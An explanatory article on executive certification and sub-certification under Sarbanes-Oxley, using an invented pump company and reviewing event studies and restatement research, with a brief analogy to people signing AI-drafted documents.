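# Executive certification and sub-certification under Sarbanes-Oxley as a model for signing AI-drafted work

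## What do executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a United States federal law of July 2002 on financial reporting by public companies. Each time a company files an annual or quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, its chief executive and its finance chief must each sign a statement about that report. The statement is called the certification, and the two people who sign it are the certifying officers. In all but the smallest companies, they cannot check the report themselves, because its figures add up transactions that other people made, recorded and summarised. People who approve work drafted by generative AI are now in a similar position.

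Congress passed the Act after two scandals. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) said Congress passed the law quickly and in a public panic, on top of a decade of smaller reforms. He criticizes parts of the Act, but the dates support his account of its speed. On June 14, 2002, the SEC proposed its own certification, and later that month it ordered the heads of large companies to swear to their recent filings. By July 30, Congress had written a differently worded certification into law, and the SEC had 30 days to bring it into force.

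False statements in company reports were illegal long before Sarbanes-Oxley, and executives who signed the reports could already be held liable for them. According to *SOX 302 Certifications*, a 2007 overview by the securities lawyer Robert Zito, the act newly required chief executives and finance chiefs to be personally involved in how their company gathers the information it must disclose.

### The six paragraphs of Section 302

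The main certification comes from Section 302 of the Act, which has six numbered paragraphs and takes up less than a page in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The SEC's rule *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (August 2002) turned those paragraphs into fixed wording and forbade officers to change it, even in ways that might seem trivial.

In paragraph 1, the officer states that he or she has reviewed the report, but Congress did not define a review. The closest guide is the SEC's estimate of the paperwork burden, which it described as the burden of "reading and thinking critically" about each report. The GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002), a check of the rule by Congress's audit office, gives the SEC's average as five hours per report, at a cost of about $1,125, for some 20,000 companies. For the standard annual report, Form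 10-K, the SEC expected certification to add about 35,000 hours a year, or roughly 0.3%, to the 12.3 million hours that companies already spent on the form. The estimate was not a standard of care, but it suggests that the SEC expected certification to add little to the work of reporting.

Paragraph 2 concerns truth. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. (A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would think it important.)

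In paragraph 3, the officer certifies that, based on their knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results. The SEC read this as a promise about the overall picture investors receive, which is broader than a promise that the company followed accounting rules. A company can apply every rule correctly and still give investors a false picture, for instance by choosing an unsuitable accounting policy or omitting an explanation that the figures need.

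Paragraph 4 covers the company's controls rather than the report itself. The officers state that they are responsible for these controls, that they have designed them so that material information "is made known to such officers by others", that they have evaluated whether the controls work, and that they have put their conclusions in the report. Congress used the phrase "internal controls", which the SEC thought too narrow for what Congress wanted, since a report also contains much that is not in the ledgers, such as new risks to the business. The SEC therefore coined the term "disclosure controls and procedures" for the procedures that ensure that a company records, processes, summarises and reports on time whatever it must disclose, and that the information reaches management early enough for a decision. The SEC did not prescribe a method for evaluating them, but it recommended that each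 company set up a committee to judge what is material and report to the senior officers.

In paragraph 5, the officers state that they have told the auditors and the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, about all significant deficiencies in internal control and any fraud that involves management or other employees with a significant role in those controls. The paragraph covers fraud "whether or not material", so the officers must disclose even a small fraud that involves these people.

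Under paragraph 6, the officers disclose changes in the controls in the report itself. Since the SEC revised this requirement in 2003, companies have had to disclose any change during the latest quarter that has materially affected internal control over financial reporting, or is reasonably likely to. The same revision required officers to evaluate disclosure controls as of the end of the period the report covers. They could previously choose any date within 90 days before filing.

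The requirement applies to annual and quarterly reports, but not to the shorter "current" reports in which companies announce single events. Only the two top officers must sign. The current rule, the eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, requires companies to file the certifications as exhibits in the specified form, and SEC staff read them. PLI's *SOX Certifications*, a note from a legal training institute, reports that in February 2026 Twist Bioscience filed a quarterly report with a certification that opened "I have reviewed this Annual Report" and named a year ending on December 31, 2025, although the company's financial year ends in September. The SEC made it file the whole report again. The mistake was only a template error, but it appeared in a statement that begins by claiming the signer has reviewed the document.

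The SEC can take action against an officer who certifies falsely, and investors can sue the officer under the general antifraud rule. However, the appeals courts in Zito's survey refused to infer guilty intent from a mistaken certification alone.

### The criminal certification

Section 906 of the Act adds a second signed statement, and Congress placed this one in the criminal code. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the chief executive and finance chief certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and that its information fairly presents the company's finances. There are two levels of penalty:

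| What the officer did | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certified while knowing that the report did not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| Wilfully certified while knowing this | $5 million | 20 years |

Both levels require knowledge, but the section doesn't explain what wilfulness adds, which is strange because wilfulness doubles the prison term.

A more important difference is that the Section 302 statement is limited to the officer's knowledge, while the Section 906 statement, as Congress prescribed it, is not. Under Section 906, the officer states without qualification that the report complies, and knowledge matters only when a prosecutor has to prove a crime. An officer who honestly believes a false report therefore signs a false statement under Section 906 but commits no offence under it.

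Companies were unsure at first how to submit this second document. Some sent it to the SEC on paper as private correspondence, and others placed it in the body of the report. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), issued after talks with the Justice Department, required all companies to attach it as an exhibit to the report.

### Management's yearly report on control

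That 2003 rule mainly implemented Section 404, which requires management to assess once a year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. This control is the process that the two top officers design or supervise to give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable and follow accounting rules. It overlaps heavily with disclosure controls, but the two are not identical. The SEC gives the example of a rule that two people must sign a company cheque. This rule protects the company's assets, so it belongs to internal control over financial reporting, but a company might reasonably leave it out of its disclosure controls. Conversely, a procedure for telling head office about a new threat to the business would be a disclosure control but not part of internal control over financial reporting.

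Management must state whether internal control is effective. The SEC will not accept a statement that nothing has come to management's attention to suggest otherwise. Management also may not call control effective if it has found even one material weakness. In 2003 the SEC defined this, in wording taken from auditing standards, as a flaw that leaves more than a relatively low risk that a material misstatement will occur and that employees doing their normal work will not catch it in time. If such a misstatement reaches the published accounts, the company may have to correct them by issuing a restatement. Cunningham points out that control quality is only loosely linked to accuracy, since a company can publish correct accounts despite weak controls or wrong ones despite strong controls.

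The SEC also requires management to support its assessment with documents and tests. "Inquiry alone", meaning asking people whether the controls work, "generally will not provide an adequate basis". Management may have staff do the testing under supervision.

Section 404(b) then requires larger companies to have an outside auditor attest to management's assessment. Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly $75 million of public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. Exemptions have been added over the years, and Cunningham says most public companies no longer need the attestation. Management at exempt companies must still make its own assessment.

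### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor the SEC appears to have changed the officers' duties in these two years. An August 2025 copy of the official text of Section 302 shows no amendments since 2002. The pressure for change has focused on the auditor's attestation. When Cunningham testified in June 2025, the House was considering a bill to change the attestation thresholds for companies with low revenue. He supported the bill and wanted regulators to give the officers' certifications more weight relative to the audit of controls.

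On May 19, 2026, the SEC went considerably further, proposing to reserve the attestation for companies with at least $2 billion of public float and five years of reporting. About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, though they make up only about 6.5% of public float, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Most companies are already exempt, so the share that would be newly exempt is smaller. The SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*. Objectors include the law professor George Georgiev (2026), who supports simpler categories but told the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He notes that the exempted companies could also drop the discussion of risk factors from their periodic reports.

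Section 302 covers every company that files periodic reports, whatever its size. Officers of the newly exempt companies would therefore still certify their controls, but no auditor would have to attest to them, so investors would have to rely more on the officers' certifications.

### Knowledge and process

Section 302 requires officers to certify both the content of the report and the internal controls behind it. Paragraphs 2 and 3 limit the certification of content to what the officer knows. Paragraph 4, which has no such limit, requires the officers to certify that they are responsible for the internal controls and have designed them so that material information reaches the officers.

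Suppose a regional manager books sales that never took place, and the finance chief signs the quarterly report. If the finance chief knew, the certification is false and probably criminal. If the finance chief did not know because nobody in the company had a duty to report such things to superiors, the statements about content are literally true, since they cover only what the officer knows, but the statement about process is false. If the company had sound procedures and the manager defeated them by lying, every sentence of the certification may be true even though the report is wrong.

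If officers promised only that the report was accurate as far as they knew, the officer who asked the fewest questions could sign most safely. The promise about process is meant to remove that advantage. The SEC also said that the knowledge limit was "not meant to change the current obligations" of officers, so it doesn't permit them to stop asking. How well this works depends on the quality of the procedures, whether anyone enforces the promise about them, and the unnamed "others" in paragraph 4. Congress didn't specify how these people should make information known, so many companies collect signed statements from staff below the officers.

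AI-drafted work is a document whose text or figures a generative AI system first produced and a person then approved. The person who signs it is in roughly the same position as a certifying officer. The signer receives a finished, fluent text that they did not write, checks some of it, and knows only of the faults that this checking found. Like the officer, the signer can therefore honestly attest only to what they know and to whatever assurance the procedure for producing and checking the draft provides. The Section 302 certification does not depend on who or what wrote the first version, so an executive whose staff used AI for part of an annual report signs the same words as before.

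The analogy with signing AI-drafted work is imperfect. A chief executive cannot recheck a multinational's accounts, but a person who signs a ten-page AI draft often could check every line. That would use up much of the time that the AI saved. Paragraph 4 also assumes that people inside the company learn of problems and can pass them on. A drafting system cannot replace those people, because nobody can discipline it for failing to report a problem.

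## How does a chain of sub-certifications work?

A sub-certification is a signed statement that many companies collect from staff below the officers before each annual or quarterly report. The employee who signs it, the sub-certifier, answers for the part of the report he or she supplied or oversaw. The certification chain is the whole set of sub-certifications and reviews that the certifying officers rely on.

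*One More Anniversary* (Lynn, 2022), written by a securities lawyer who worked at the SEC while it was putting the Act into effect, explains that neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications. The SEC has also given no substantive guidance on how to use them, according to Lynn. Companies had to design the practice themselves, and did so in different ways.

### Why companies adopted the practice

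Companies adopted sub-certification partly to gather information. A finance chief is unlikely to know that a distant factory is in dispute with its largest customer, but the factory's managers will know, and a questionnaire gives them a set time to mention it. Sub-certification also ties each part of the report to a named person. David Richards, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told Compliance Week that sub-certifications make a specific person responsible for a defined process.

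They also wanted evidence of the officer's good faith. Under Section 906, a prosecutor must prove guilty knowledge, and Lynn points out that this is harder if the officer's own staff had stated in writing that the report complied. Lynn adds that specific statements help the officer more than general ones.

These two purposes can conflict. An officer who wants information should want frank answers, including awkward ones, but a file of clean forms offers better protection. If a sub-certifier reports a problem and nobody follows it up, the form becomes evidence that someone warned the officer. Lynn acknowledges that some people also suspect the top two officers of using the forms to push responsibility down to their subordinates. *Please Sign Here*, FindLaw's guide for certifying officers, warns that responsibility may end up with someone other than the officer, or that nobody may be able to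 tell where it lies.

The practice spread quickly. By September 2003, 85% of the 300 finance chiefs surveyed by the consultancy Protiviti had policies and procedures to support the certification, according to PLANSPONSOR's *CFOs Report On Sarbanes-Oxley Obstacles* (2003), though these did not necessarily include sub-certifications. The Association for Financial Professionals, a trade group for corporate treasury and finance staff, asked about sub-certifications directly in June 2003, but published accounts of its survey conflict. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reported that over two-thirds of 555 respondents had to certify the information they provided. PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Asking Financial Professionals to 'Subcertify' Financial Data* (2003) put the share at about a third, and *Regulatory briefs*, a news column on risk.net, put it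 at nearly a third of 425 respondents. None of the three explains the difference. A third is the safer figure because two accounts agree on it, and it is still a large share for a voluntary practice less than a year old.

These early sub-certifiers signed for particular account balances, for passages in the footnotes or in management's discussion of the results, and for the controls in their own departments. Nearly 80% told the association that they were highly or moderately concerned about their liability, and 23% had sought legal advice. Almost all who sought advice went to the company's lawyer, whose client is the company, not the employee.

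### How common sub-certifications are now

The best recent figures come from a November and December 2025 survey by the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body for corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers. The accounting and consulting firm EY analysed the survey in *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (July 2026). Of the 102 companies that answered, 92% collect sub-certifications every quarter, and 84% have more than ten sub-certifiers. Half have between 11 and 30, and a quarter have more than 50.

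These figures probably overstate how common and how formal the practice is among public companies. All the respondents are members of the Society, so their companies employ governance specialists, and no company worth less than about $50 million took part. EY's report also recommends closer links between sub-certifiers and the disclosure committee, more training and specialised software. These recommendations are less useful than the percentages because EY advises companies on governance and reporting and could sell them this work.

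### One quarterly report at an invented company

Halvery Pumps and all its dates and figures are invented. The company makes industrial pumps in four divisions, sells about $300 million worth a quarter, and has 30 sub-certifiers.

On March 28, three days before the quarter ends, one Halvery division ships pumps worth $2.4 million to a distributor, and a clerk enters the sale in the division's ledger. The division's controller, who runs its accounts, closes the books on April 8. By April 12, head office has combined the four ledgers and drafted the quarterly report. Nobody there has looked at this order, which appears in the ledger as an ordinary sale. But a regional sales manager has promised the distributor by email that it can return any pumps it hasn't sold by the end of the summer, so Halvery shouldn't count the whole $2.4 million as revenue yet.

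At Halvery, the corporate controller's office sends out the questionnaires on April 13 and wants them back by April 22. The controller or chief accounting officer runs the process at 57% of the companies in the 2025 survey, and the corporate secretary runs it at 22%. Like Halvery, 57% of the companies have automated the process with software, while 26% combine software with manual work and 16% still rely mainly on emails, spreadsheets and similar tools.

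Halvery's 30 sub-certifiers are:

- the presidents and controllers of the four divisions (eight people)
- six heads of finance functions, such as tax and treasury
- eight heads of other departments, including legal, human resources and information technology
- eight employees who each run an important control, such as the stock count

The regional sales manager is normally not among the sub-certifiers. EY reports that finance staff sign at 96% of companies, lawyers at 83% and the heads of business units at 81%, but sales departments sign at only 18% and regional leaders at 15%. Sub-certifiers are usually senior. Top executives other than the two certifying officers sign at 71% of companies and senior vice presidents at 66%, but managers sign at only 9%. Outside suppliers rarely sign. A division president who signs for the division's sales therefore relies on other people's word, as the finance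 chief does, though the president is closer to the sales.

Advisers disagree about how far down a company sub-certification should go. Deloitte's *Refocus your 302 certification programs lens* lists a lack of ownership among business leads and the people who run controls as a common weakness, and suggests designing sub-certifications to make them accountable. Deloitte, like EY, sells help with this. Half of the surveyed companies have the people who run controls sign. Donald Meiers, a lawyer at Steptoe & Johnson, complained in Compliance Week that companies demand signatures from people with neither the responsibility nor the expertise to give them. He preferred to start with five or six critical people beyond the two officers. His approach works only if those few ask their own staff good questions before they sign. A longer list includes people who know the facts, but they may not recognise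 which facts belong in a report to investors.

### What the forms contain

Sub-certifiers mostly confirm that they followed the rules. At 85% of companies, they acknowledge that they complied with the internal controls in their area, and at 82%, with the laws and regulations their area is responsible for. Fewer companies ask specific questions to uncover new information. In the 2025 survey, 58% ask about events after the end of the period, 49% about undisclosed problems or events involving customers, suppliers or partners, and 41% about undisclosed deals with related parties, such as directors or their families. Only 10% ask about staffing troubles such as high turnover.

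The distributor's right to return the pumps would fall under customers and partners, so at about half of the companies no specific question would prompt the division's controller to consider it. The controller could acknowledge complying with every control without thinking of the sales manager's emails.

Lawyers have long advised companies to tailor each sub-certification to the person who signs it. Chris Hall of Perkins Coie told Compliance Week that companies commonly copy the Section 302 wording down the chain of command without adding the detail that would make it useful. FindLaw recommends basing each form on what the signer personally knows and is responsible for, and suggests that affirming specific facts is sometimes more useful than affirming general conclusions. Halvery's form for the divisions, for example, includes the sentence "I have asked each regional sales manager whether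 any customer may return goods, and I have listed every such agreement." An honest signer has to talk to the sales managers before signing that sentence, which a general statement of fairness would not require.

Most companies have not followed this advice. In the 2025 survey, 68% give every sub-certifier the same form. Most of the remaining 32% add a few targeted questions to a common form, so only about one company in ten uses two or more separate versions. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, summarised an earlier survey of about 100 of the Society's members, in which just over 48% used a single version. The question differed between the two surveys, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign of a move towards tailoring. In the earlier survey, people in some roles commonly certified the entire report and others only their own area. The head of tax, say, can hardly know whether the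 whole report is right, so signing all of it adds little to signing the tax note.

Many companies also give sub-certifiers little training. About 44% give new sub-certifiers a one-to-one orientation, and EY says that an equal share have no formal process for preparing them. Only 3% require recurring training. Stephen Poss, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, told Compliance Week that sub-certifiers should ideally learn how their form fits into the officers' certification and why others will rely on it. An employee who has learned neither may reasonably see the form as routine quarterly paperwork.

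### What happens to an exception

The division's controller calls the regional sales managers on April 20 because of the question on the form, and one of them mentions the email. The controller then reports the promise as an exception, which is a problem or doubt that a sub-certifier discloses instead of signing without comment.

By the deadline, 27 of the 30 forms are back. Somebody in the corporate controller's office calls the other three people, as 74% of the surveyed companies would. At 14% of companies, a late form goes automatically to the next level of management. A late form usually means only that the person is behind, but it may mean they do not want to sign. Lynn advises companies to plan for an outright refusal. Without a plan, a company may be tempted to find a more willing signer.

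Head-office accountants and the general counsel then examine the exception. Finance or accounting staff most often do this work, frequently with legal or compliance staff, though about a third of companies told the Society that they have no formal process for it. At Halvery, they read the email, estimate that a third of the pumps will come back, and take $800,000, less than 0.3% of sales, out of the quarter's revenue. FindLaw warns that under SEC staff guidance even small amounts can be material, and this one might be if it decided whether the company met its forecast. The accountants also check whether anyone in the other three divisions has made a similar promise, and find that no one has. This check matters more than the $800,000 because a habit of unrecorded promises would make the revenue figures unreliable in every quarter.

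Cases like this seem to be uncommon. EY describes companies' experience as mixed, and many say that sub-certifications have never, or only infrequently, raised a concern that needed further work. One respondent said that formal concerns were rare but that the process could prompt conversations and suggested edits to the draft. So a low count of exceptions does not prove that the forms are useless. If Halvery's division controller had discovered the promise and corrected the ledger before signing, the form would have listed no exception. But the count would also be low if people signed without looking, or if having to sign did little to make a reluctant employee speak up. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to check the facts behind some of the forms that list no exceptions.

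The timing also limits what a company can do with an exception. In the 2025 survey, 79% of companies send the forms out after the period ends, and most give people two weeks or less to return them. EY explains that this lets sub-certifiers cover the whole period and anything that came up while the accountants were closing the books. But a serious exception then arrives when the report is nearly finished. An article in FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives, warns that when leaders depend on inconsistent sub-certifications, pressure builds late in the cycle, when they have the least time to act.

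Some companies may soon collect sub-certifications twice a year instead of four times. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file a report every six months instead of every quarter, and Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* lists the proposal as still under way. Companies that chose this option could still announce quarterly results in earnings releases, which officers do not have to certify.

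### The two committees

Halvery's disclosure committee meets on April 27. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002. The members are managers who decide what the report must disclose and whether the draft discloses it. *Disclosure committees becoming widespread* describes an early Protiviti poll of some 300 public companies. Almost half had formed a committee, including 74% of the large companies and 33% of the small ones. By 2020, 96% of the public companies in a survey of the Society's members had one or something similar (Morrison, 2020, *SOX Disclosure Committee Practices*).

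The members nearly always include the controller or chief accounting officer, the general counsel, the corporate secretary and the head of investor relations, and outside lawyers and the external auditor often sit in. Most committees meet every quarter, have a written charter and keep minutes. Nearly all reviewed accounting disclosures, but only 58% reviewed litigation disclosures. Their scope has since widened, and the Society for Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Committees Continue to Evolve to Meet New Expectations* reports that 60% now regularly review cybersecurity disclosures, up from 32% in 2021.

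The committee often does not see the sub-certifications. In the 2025 survey, 44% of companies keep sub-certification separate from the committee's work, 37% give the committee a summary of the results, and 18% give it the detailed answers. (EY's overview puts the last two groups at 38% combined, but the separate figures are more likely to be right because all three total 99%.) Only about half of the companies require the forms to be in before the committee meets, so a committee can approve the wording of a report before some of the people who know its subject best have answered.

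The gap is probably smaller in practice than it appears from these figures. The controller usually runs the sub-certification process and nearly always sits on the disclosure committee, so most committees have a member who knows what the forms contain. But the committee then depends on the controller to mention an exception, and the controller may also be responsible for the accounts it calls into question. At Halvery, the committee gets a one-page summary of the 30 forms with the exception written out in full. It approves the corrected revenue figure and records its reasons in the minutes.

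The audit committee, which meets on April 30, sees less of the results. EY found that 62% of companies tell the committee something about them. The most common method, at 29%, is to report only unusual results that may need discussion, while 27% give a brief oral account and 12% put a summary in the committee's papers.

Companies can choose, within limits, how much of this to pass on. If Halvery's officers conclude that the unrecorded promise reveals a significant deficiency in internal control, paragraph 5 requires them to tell the audit committee and the auditors. In the invented case, the finance chief reports the promise without waiting to decide how to classify it.

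### What the officer holds when signing

On May 4, Halvery's finance chief has the final report, the summary of the forms, a note on how the accountants resolved the exception, the disclosure committee's minutes and the results of the quarter's evaluation of controls. Apart from the report, nearly all of these documents are other people's accounts of their own work.

Lawyers have warned since the early years of sub-certification that officers should not rely on it alone. According to Poss, some chief executives and finance chiefs believe that a stack of sub-certifications is enough for them to sign. He told Compliance Week that the forms "are not a substitute for diligence and knowledge". Lynn adds that they cannot replace working controls either. Jim DeLoach, a risk consultant at Protiviti, said a chain of signatures provides no substantive evidence for management's yearly assessment under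 Section 404 unless the people who run each control assess whether it is working. He thought most companies were not doing sub-certification effectively.

FindLaw lists four questions for the officer to ask about the report: what supports each statement, who has verified it, what the risks of error are, and whether anything is missing. It says an officer should be able to explain the basis for believing every statement. Few officers can do this alone, and at a large company it would take far more than the SEC's average of five hours per report. But they can pick the parts where an error would do the most damage and question the people who signed for those parts.

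Halvery's finance chief does this with the exception. The accountants have already corrected the revenue, so the finance chief asks how the company would have learned of the promise if the division's controller had not made those phone calls. The controller answers that it would not have learned until the distributor sent the pumps back. The finance chief signs the report because the figures are now right, and asks for a new control requiring sales managers to send any such promise to the accounts department before the pumps ship.

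## Did certification make financial reports more reliable?

Halvery's finance chief signed a corrected report because a question on a form prompted the right phone calls. Whether certification had that effect at real companies is harder to tell, because nobody can count the errors that officers prevented. Researchers have instead relied on share prices and restatements. A company's share price should rise if investors trust its figures more once its officers have sworn to them. A restatement proves that a certified report was wrong, and researchers can then check whether the company had warned of the weakness behind the error.

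### The order of June 2002

The share-price studies are based on an SEC order of June 27, 2002, about a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law. The SEC told the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with 2001 revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their latest annual report and later filings were accurate. An officer who could not do so had to explain why, also under oath. Most of the companies had until August 14. From July 29, the SEC posted a daily list of the certifications it had received, so investors could see who had signed.

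Nearly all the companies signed. Griffin (2003), an accounting professor who sent the SEC a study he wrote with David Lont, counted 695 companies with the August deadline and found that 631 met it. Other researchers counted 688 companies and found that more than 95% met the deadline. But by the end of the day after the deadline, only 334 certifications fully met the SEC's instructions, according to Griffin and Lont, and the rest needed further analysis or information.

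The order applied only to companies with revenue above a threshold, and those companies complied on different days over about two weeks. Researchers could therefore compare companies under the order with companies outside it, and compare a company's share price on its own certification day with its price on other days.

### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unconnected with certification, so a researcher first has to estimate what a share would have done anyway. The usual method is to take a period before the event and fit a line to it:

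expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average drift. The researcher subtracts the expected return from the actual return on the day of the event to get the abnormal return. Suppose a share has no drift and normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises 1% and the share rises 1.7%, the abnormal return is 0.5%, or 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The researcher then averages the abnormal returns across the companies and checks whether the average is larger than ordinary daily noise would produce.

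That check assumes that each company's result is independent evidence. The results were not independent in August 2002, because many companies certified on the same few days and any other news on those days affected them all. The better studies account for this, but their samples still provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would.

### Four studies of the same order

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied the 688 companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, first circulated in 2002. They found that share prices did not react when companies certified, or on August 15 for the companies that had failed to certify. Trading volume and volatility did not change significantly either. Haslem's explanation, quoted in Yeager's university news article *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

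This is plausible, especially for the companies that missed the deadline. Most were already bankrupt or had accounting troubles that newspapers had covered for months, so their failure to certify surprised nobody. To learn how investors value a signature, researchers would need cases in which officers of reputable companies unexpectedly refused to sign, and there were almost none in the summer of 2002.

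Griffin and Lont thought the null result came partly from the method. If one company's stock rises 2% on its certification day and another's falls 2%, the average is zero even though investors reacted to both. Griffin and Lont therefore measured only the size of each abnormal move, the unsigned return. For 645 of the companies, they compared these moves with the same companies' moves around similar filings from 1995 to 2001. The moves were unusually large around June 27, when the order took effect, around July 25, when Congress passed the Act, and around August 2, when the SEC proposed to extend certification to all companies. They were also larger for companies that certified on August 14, but not for companies that certified on other days.

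They criticized the earlier study's methods too. Bhattacharya and his co-authors had divided each day's move by an average that included the days being tested, which makes an unusual day look more ordinary. They also had not accounted for earnings announcements, some of which fell on the same dates.

These criticisms are fair, but the size of a stock return, without its direction, cannot show whether investors were reassured or alarmed. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification and the rest of the Act would cost. A large move on the day Congress passed a long and hurried law could be a response to any part of it. The result for August 14, the date most closely tied to actual signatures, also depended on the benchmark. When Griffin and Lont compared each company with its industry instead of the whole market, the estimate shrank by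 more than a quarter and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that companies whose officers certified by August 14 had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell their shares also narrowed. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other party to a trade knows more than they do, so the narrowing suggests that they felt less at a disadvantage. The gains were larger at companies under investigation, companies that booked revenue aggressively, and clients of Arthur Andersen, which had been Enron's auditor. Investors had the most reason to doubt these companies' accounts, and it is hard to see why these companies would gain more than others unless certification carried some information.

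Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 42 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so she expected certification to matter more for banks than for manufacturers. On average, the companies' stocks gained 30 to 60 basis points on the day they certified. Nearly all of that gain came from the twelve that certified by August 9, and the first two, which certified on July 31, gained 200 to 250 basis points. Stocks also gained more at companies with more hard-to-judge business and property loans.

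By 2005, Hirtle had removed a few companies that were not really banks and several banks with other news on the same day, such as Citigroup, which gained from a rescue package for Brazil. The average gain on certification day fell from 30–60 points to 20–30 and was no longer statistically significant. But the other banks' shares had also risen on July 31, when the first two banks signed. If investors concluded that day that the rest would sign too, much of the gain would have come before the later signatures. When Hirtle added each bank's abnormal return on July 31 to the one on its own certification day, the total was 85–100 points.

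That total depends heavily on a single day. As a check, Hirtle looked at the 25 next-largest banks, which were too small to fall under the order. They showed no abnormal gain on July 31 or on the days when the larger banks certified, so general good news about banking is an unlikely explanation. The comparison banks were much smaller on average, but the smaller banks under the order did gain. This is probably the best design of the four because it includes a group that did not have to sign, but it covers only one industry, which federal examiners already supervised.

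The four results conflict less than they appear to. Most of the 947 companies had reputations that an oath could not improve much, so the average gain across all of them could be near zero even if less trusted companies gained. Investors also seem to have considered who was signing. *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification* reports a larger gain where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares or sat on more outside boards. Still, Chang and colleagues found a positive average gain and Bhattacharya and his co-authors did not, and differences in the companies they studied may not fully explain that.

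### Why a price rise does not measure accuracy

In August 2002, officers mostly swore to reports they had already published, so the oath could make the figures more accurate only if an officer found a mistake while preparing to sign and corrected it. Griffin and Lont note that the first certifications did not lead to the many restatements one might have predicted. Either the reports were mostly sound or the officers did not look hard enough to find the errors, and share prices cannot show which is true.

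An abnormal return measures a change in what investors believe. A dishonest officer who signs convincingly can raise the share price as much as an honest one, and an accurate certification does not raise the share price of a company that everybody already trusts. Haslem drew the opposite lesson from the lack of a reaction and told Yeager that the requirement "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit". That does not follow either, because if certification made officers more careful in later years, the benefit would be in later reports, which investors in August 2002 could not yet see.

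Hirtle found that analysts' forecasts of the certifying banks' earnings moved closer together in the year after certification, which would be consistent with more reliable financial reports, but she called the evidence preliminary. The summer of 2002 was also an unusually anxious time, and forecasts might have converged afterwards without certification.

### Weaknesses that companies reported too late

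Restatements are more direct evidence of reliability, because a restatement establishes that the original report was wrong. For *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) collected companies that had restated their accounts, read what each company said about the cause, and kept those whose errors came from a weakness in internal control. That was 78% of the restating companies, according to *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms* (Janssen, 2018), a master's thesis that repeats part of the work. The data ran from November 2004, when the yearly Section 404 reports began, to the end of 2009. Rice and Weber then read the control reports that the companies had filed with the wrong accounts.

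Only 32.4% of those companies had reported a material weakness at the time. At the other two-thirds, management and the auditors had both called the controls effective. Rice and Weber add that the share reporting a weakness fell over the period. The number of weaknesses that companies reported each year was also falling. Rice and Weber's result suggests that at least part of that decline came from companies reporting fewer of the weaknesses they had, rather than from better controls.

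A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). Before the restatement, 134 had reported a weakness and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 disclosed one afterward. So of the 448 companies that eventually acknowledged a weakness, 30% had done so before restating. This is close to the 32.4% in the earlier study, but the two samples overlap, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

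Two-thirds is a bad failure rate, but it applies only to companies that later restated their accounts. A company that found a weakness, reported it and fixed it before any error reached the accounts would not be in the sample, and Rice and Weber acknowledge that their result may not apply to such companies. The rate also reflects some hindsight, because audit regulators treat a restatement as a strong sign of a material weakness. A flaw that looked minor in March can be judged material in November because of an error it let through.

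Management and auditors may have missed the weaknesses, or found them and not reported them. More testing would help with undetected weaknesses but not with a company that prefers to keep quiet. When the SEC considered a wider exemption from the auditor's attestation in 2020, it also treated how common weak controls were separately from whether they were detected and disclosed (*Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, Federal Register, 2020). Rice and Weber found signs of both problems. Companies whose auditors put in more effort were more likely to report weaknesses, which suggests that some weaknesses went undetected. But companies that needed outside financing were less likely to report them, as were those that paid their auditors more for other services. Both conditions give somebody a reason to keep quiet about a weakness, and neither should make it much harder to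 find.

Companies that had recently changed their managers or their auditor were more likely to report a weakness. Janssen attributes this to newcomers being able to blame their predecessors. If so, the people most willing to report a weakness were those least responsible for it, which is a problem for a system that makes the responsible officer sign.

Janssen reran the analysis over a longer period and confirmed most of these patterns, with company size the one clear exception. Rice and Weber had found larger companies less likely to report a weakness, while Janssen found them more likely to. Janssen's sample is less reliable because he treated every restatement as proof of a weakness instead of checking the causes by hand. Even so, the effect of size is best treated as unsettled.

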